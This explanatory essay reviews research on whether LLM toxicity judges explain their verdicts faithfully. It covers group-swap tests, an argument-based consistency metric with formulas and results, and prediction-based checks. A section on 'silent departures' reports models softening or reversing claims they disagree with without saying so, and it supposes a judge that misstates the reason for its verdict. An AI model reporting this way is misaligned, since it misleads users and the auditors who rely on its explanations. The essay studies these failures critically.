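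Qwen3-4B labelled only 86 of the 4,000 verdicts biased, and swapping the group affected those verdicts less than the rest. It changed their probability by 0.065 percentage points on average, compared with 2.59 points for the verdicts labelled unbiased. All 86 were "toxic" verdicts, so the model may have been reacting to blatantly offensive comments, for which the group makes little difference. The labels from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B matched the effect of the swap better, with an average change of 4.42 points for the verdicts it labelled biased and 2.35 points for the others.

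The researchers also asked each model to pick the five words that best justified a verdict, and checked whether these included the name of a group. For Qwen3-4B, verdicts whose chosen words named a group changed by 3.55 points when the group was swapped, and the rest by 1.49, so the chosen words gave some information about the group's role. Measuring inside the network how strongly the verdict responds to small changes in each word's numerical representation predicted much better which verdicts would change. The half of the verdicts that responded most to the group's name changed by 5.02 points on average when the group was swapped, and the other half by 0.09.

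A platform that wants to know whether a judge is biased should therefore swap the groups named in a text and compare the verdicts or, if it has access to the network, measure how sensitive the network is to group names. Asking the model whether it is biased is less reliable. The study tested small models and left out reasoning models, so current judges may explain more accurately how they reach their verdicts.

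### Argument-based Consistency, step by step

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues developed a more elaborate form of questioning specifically for toxicity. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* treats an explanation as an argument and tests whether the model's further answers are consistent with it. The method doesn't change the comment, so it avoids the problems of removing words. The researchers question the model in three rounds, each in a new conversation.

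The table applies these questions to the hiring comment. Suppose the judge labels it toxic and gives two reasons: (1) it implies that women are less qualified, and (2) it presents hiring women as a burden on the employer.

| Stage | What the model has to answer | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Justify | Is the text toxic, and why? The reasons must be non-redundant and jointly sufficient. | Toxic, with reasons 1 and 2 |
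| Uphold the reasons | Given both reasons, is another one required, based only on the text? Is another one required, based on outside information? | No, both times |
| Uphold the verdict | Given only reason 1, is another reason required? Given only reason 2, is another reason required? | No, both times |

If the judge instead calls the comment harmless, the researchers leave out one reason at a time in the last stage, such as "It contains no slur", and ask whether another reason is needed. The consistent answer is now yes. Mothilal and colleagues argue that one kind of harm is enough to make a text toxic, but that a text is harmless only if every kind is absent.

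The scores depend on how confidently the model writes each reason or decision. In simplified notation, the confidence is

C = exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p is the probability that the model gave each token, and w is the token's share of the sentence's meaning, so the weights add up to 1. The weights come from a separate model, which measures how much removing each token changes the meaning. Suppose a reason has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the middle one carries 60% of the meaning and the others 20% each. Then C = 0.62. With equal weights it would be 0.71, so a low probability lowers the score more when the token is important.

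Six metrics combine this confidence with measures of similarity in meaning. All of them run from 0 to 1.

| Metric | What it measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | Confidence in the original reasons (80%) and their similarity to the comment (20%) | High |
| Diversity in support | How much the original reasons differ from each other, weighted by confidence | High |
| Unused internal information | How confident and new any extra reasons from the text are | Low |
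| Unused external information | The same for extra reasons from outside the text | Low |
| Reason sufficiency | Whether the model confidently accepts one reason as enough for "toxic", without adding informative new ones | High |
| Reason necessity | Whether the model notices that a reason for "not toxic" is missing, and supplies it again | High |

The formula for reason sufficiency is

RS = w × C(decision) × (1 − I)

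The weight w is 1 if the model's answer is that the single reason is enough, 0.5 if the answer is "unsure" and 0.1 if it is "not enough". The term I is the average confidence and novelty of any added reasons. If the answer is "enough" with a confidence of 0.8, but the added reasons give I = 0.4, the score is 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the answer is "not enough" with the same confidence, the score can't exceed 0.08.

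### What the four models did

The researchers tested Ministral 8B and Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used 1,024 texts from each of five datasets: CivilComments, HateXplain, ToxiGen, RealToxicityPrompts (human-written openings that a language model continued) and ImplicitToxicity (subtly toxic replies by a language model). The table shows the range across datasets.

| Model | Strength of support | Single reasons accepted as enough | Reason sufficiency | Reason necessity |
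|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.59–0.61 | 1–3% | 0.04 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Llama 8B | 0.56–0.58 | 73–81% | 0.34–0.38 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Llama 70B | 0.69–0.72 | 8–30% | 0.06–0.14 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.54–0.56 | 0% | 0.04 | 0.24–0.34 |

Llama 70B gave the strongest reasons and usually confirmed them as a set. In 89–98% of cases, depending on the dataset, it answered that it needed no further reason from the text. But when given only one of its reasons for calling a text toxic, it usually answered that the reason wasn't enough.

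Llama 8B usually accepted single reasons but often contradicted itself by adding more. When tested on its full set of reasons, it rated them sufficient for roughly 40–60% of texts but added new ones at least 80% of the time.

The other two models often didn't answer the question. When given a single reason, Llama 3B produced an irrelevant decision in 60–75% of cases and Ministral in 51–61%, for example by repeating that the text was toxic. Ministral's high score for reason necessity is also misleading, because its output almost always called for more reasons, whatever the verdict, and that is the right answer when the verdict is "not toxic". On HateXplain, this score is based on only two posts.

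For example, one commenter in CivilComments insulted a businessman, said he should be "drawn and quartered", and complained that their own spouse would lose a pension. Llama 8B labelled the comment toxic and gave four reasons. It then classed the profanity and violent language as insufficient to justify the verdict (reason sufficiency score 0.04), but the mention of the lost pension as sufficient (0.80). These judgements clearly don't follow a sensible standard, yet the metric gave the absurd one the higher score.

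### Does the method measure what it should?

That example shows a problem with the premise that any one reason should be enough. Mothilal and colleagues defend the premise as a precaution, since a text that is clearly harmful in one way shouldn't pass because it is harmless in others. This works if every reason identifies a serious harm. But models also give weak reasons, and the metric penalises a model for correctly judging that a weak reason isn't enough.

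The premise fits some definitions of toxicity better than others. Under most definitions of hate speech, neither "it is hostile" nor "it is about women" is enough to make a comment hate speech. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity also has two parts. Llama 70B's answers are therefore not necessarily contradictory, because two reasons can be enough together even if neither is enough alone.

The prompts also contribute to the apparent contradictions. The researchers ask whether another reason is required, then tell the model to provide any additional reasons it has identified. Llama 8B could follow both instructions by answering that no more reasons are required and then listing some that are merely relevant. In the first prompt, the researchers also request non-redundant reasons, meaning reasons that differ in content, but if one reason is enough to justify the verdict, the others are redundant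 as justification.

Strength of support mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. If a model splits its probability between "less qualified" and "less capable", its confidence falls, although both express the same idea. Llama 70B's higher score might mean that it gives better reasons, or only that its wording is more predictable. The scores for "not toxic" verdicts are also limited because most of those verdicts contradicted the datasets, from which the researchers chose only texts labelled toxic or scored at 0.5 or higher.

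Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human judgments to validate the metrics against. They did check that the scores move in the expected direction when they alter the explanations. For example, swapping reasons between texts lowered strength of support by 17%. But they also halved the confidence of each swapped reason by hand, and confidence makes up 80% of the metric, so the halving itself caused much of the drop. A better check would be to ask people which explanations are coherent and compare their answers with the scores.

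Even a perfect measure of consistency wouldn't establish faithfulness. Suppose a judge flags every comment that mentions women but always explains that the comment implies women are less qualified. It could uphold that explanation at all three stages without ever mentioning the real cause. Mothilal and colleagues accept that consistency may not be sufficient for faithfulness. Each stage also starts a new conversation, so the model is only assessing a list of reasons, as it could with a list written by another model. If it upheld another model's reasons just as often, upholding its own would be little evidence of how it reached its verdict.

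The method is more useful for finding unreliable explanations. If a model classes a threat as insufficient to make a comment toxic but a mention of a lost pension as sufficient, a platform has good reason to doubt its explanations, whatever happens inside the network. But the method requires token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer provide.

### Do explanations help predict other verdicts?

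A faithful explanation should help people predict the model's verdicts on other comments. If the explanation for flagging the hiring comment is that it implies a group is less qualified, the model should also flag the same comment about immigrants. If it doesn't, the explanation is incomplete.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested the faithfulness of models' explanations by having other models predict a model's behaviour with and without them. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Weak models gave less faithful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations weren't consistently more faithful.

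This is the best evidence that explanations contain information about how models decide. It also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness as a matter of degree, because the explanations helped but left most wrong predictions uncorrected. The result may not hold for toxicity, where group names may influence verdicts in ways that explanations omit. Swapping the identity group named in a text would be a good test, since people could read the explanation for one version and predict the verdict on another.

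### Silent departures from the instructions

A judge may also replace the standard in its instructions with its own without saying so. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when models had to report what a document says. The study used pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what models believe. Models often softened, corrected or reversed claims they disagreed with, without telling the reader.

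Most of the study concerns summaries, but one version resembles judging. The models had to choose one of three labels for how a document related to a statement, so they couldn't hedge. On safety topics, which included health misinformation and social bias, they were faithful to the document 33.0 percentage points less often when they disagreed with its claim. The gap was 13.2 points on factual and mathematical topics and 0.8 points on subjective ones. These figures are averages over 19 versions of open-weight models.

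A toxicity judge's explanation is most likely to misstate the reason for its verdict when a platform's rule is narrower than what the model was trained to treat as harmful. If the rule bans only threats, for instance, the model might flag a racist generalisation because of its training but explain that the comment is "threatening". This conflict doesn't arise when the rule and the training both count a comment as harmful.

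It is unclear whether judges do this often. In Wang and Song's test, Hy4 did nearly the opposite, excusing hostility towards immigrants because the definition didn't list them. The models in Zahraei and colleagues' study reported a text's content rather than applying a rule to it. A platform could test its own judge by giving it a deliberately narrow rule and offensive comments that don't break it, then counting how many it flags and checking whether its explanations mention going beyond the rule.

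### What an unfaithful explanation is still good for

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its verdict, because it shows users the standard the verdict is supposed to rest on. If a platform removes the hiring comment because it "implies that women are less qualified", the author can argue that it doesn't, and a moderator can check whether the platform's rules prohibit such a claim.

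The platform can also compare explanations across comments. If hostility towards women is excused as personal in one explanation but the same hostility towards trans people is not excused in another, as in Wang and Song's test, the platform is giving its users inconsistent standards, which is a problem even if neither explanation is faithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues take a similar view. They want people to treat explanations as arguments to examine and contest, and to use them in audits of automated decisions. But they warn that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". Suppose the person who wrote the hiring comment accepts the judge's reason and writes instead, "We should hire more women, and they will easily meet our standards." If the judge was reacting to the word "women", it may flag the new comment too. The commenter would have fixed the stated problem but not the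 real one, and a developer who relied on the same explanation to fix the judge would make the same mistake.
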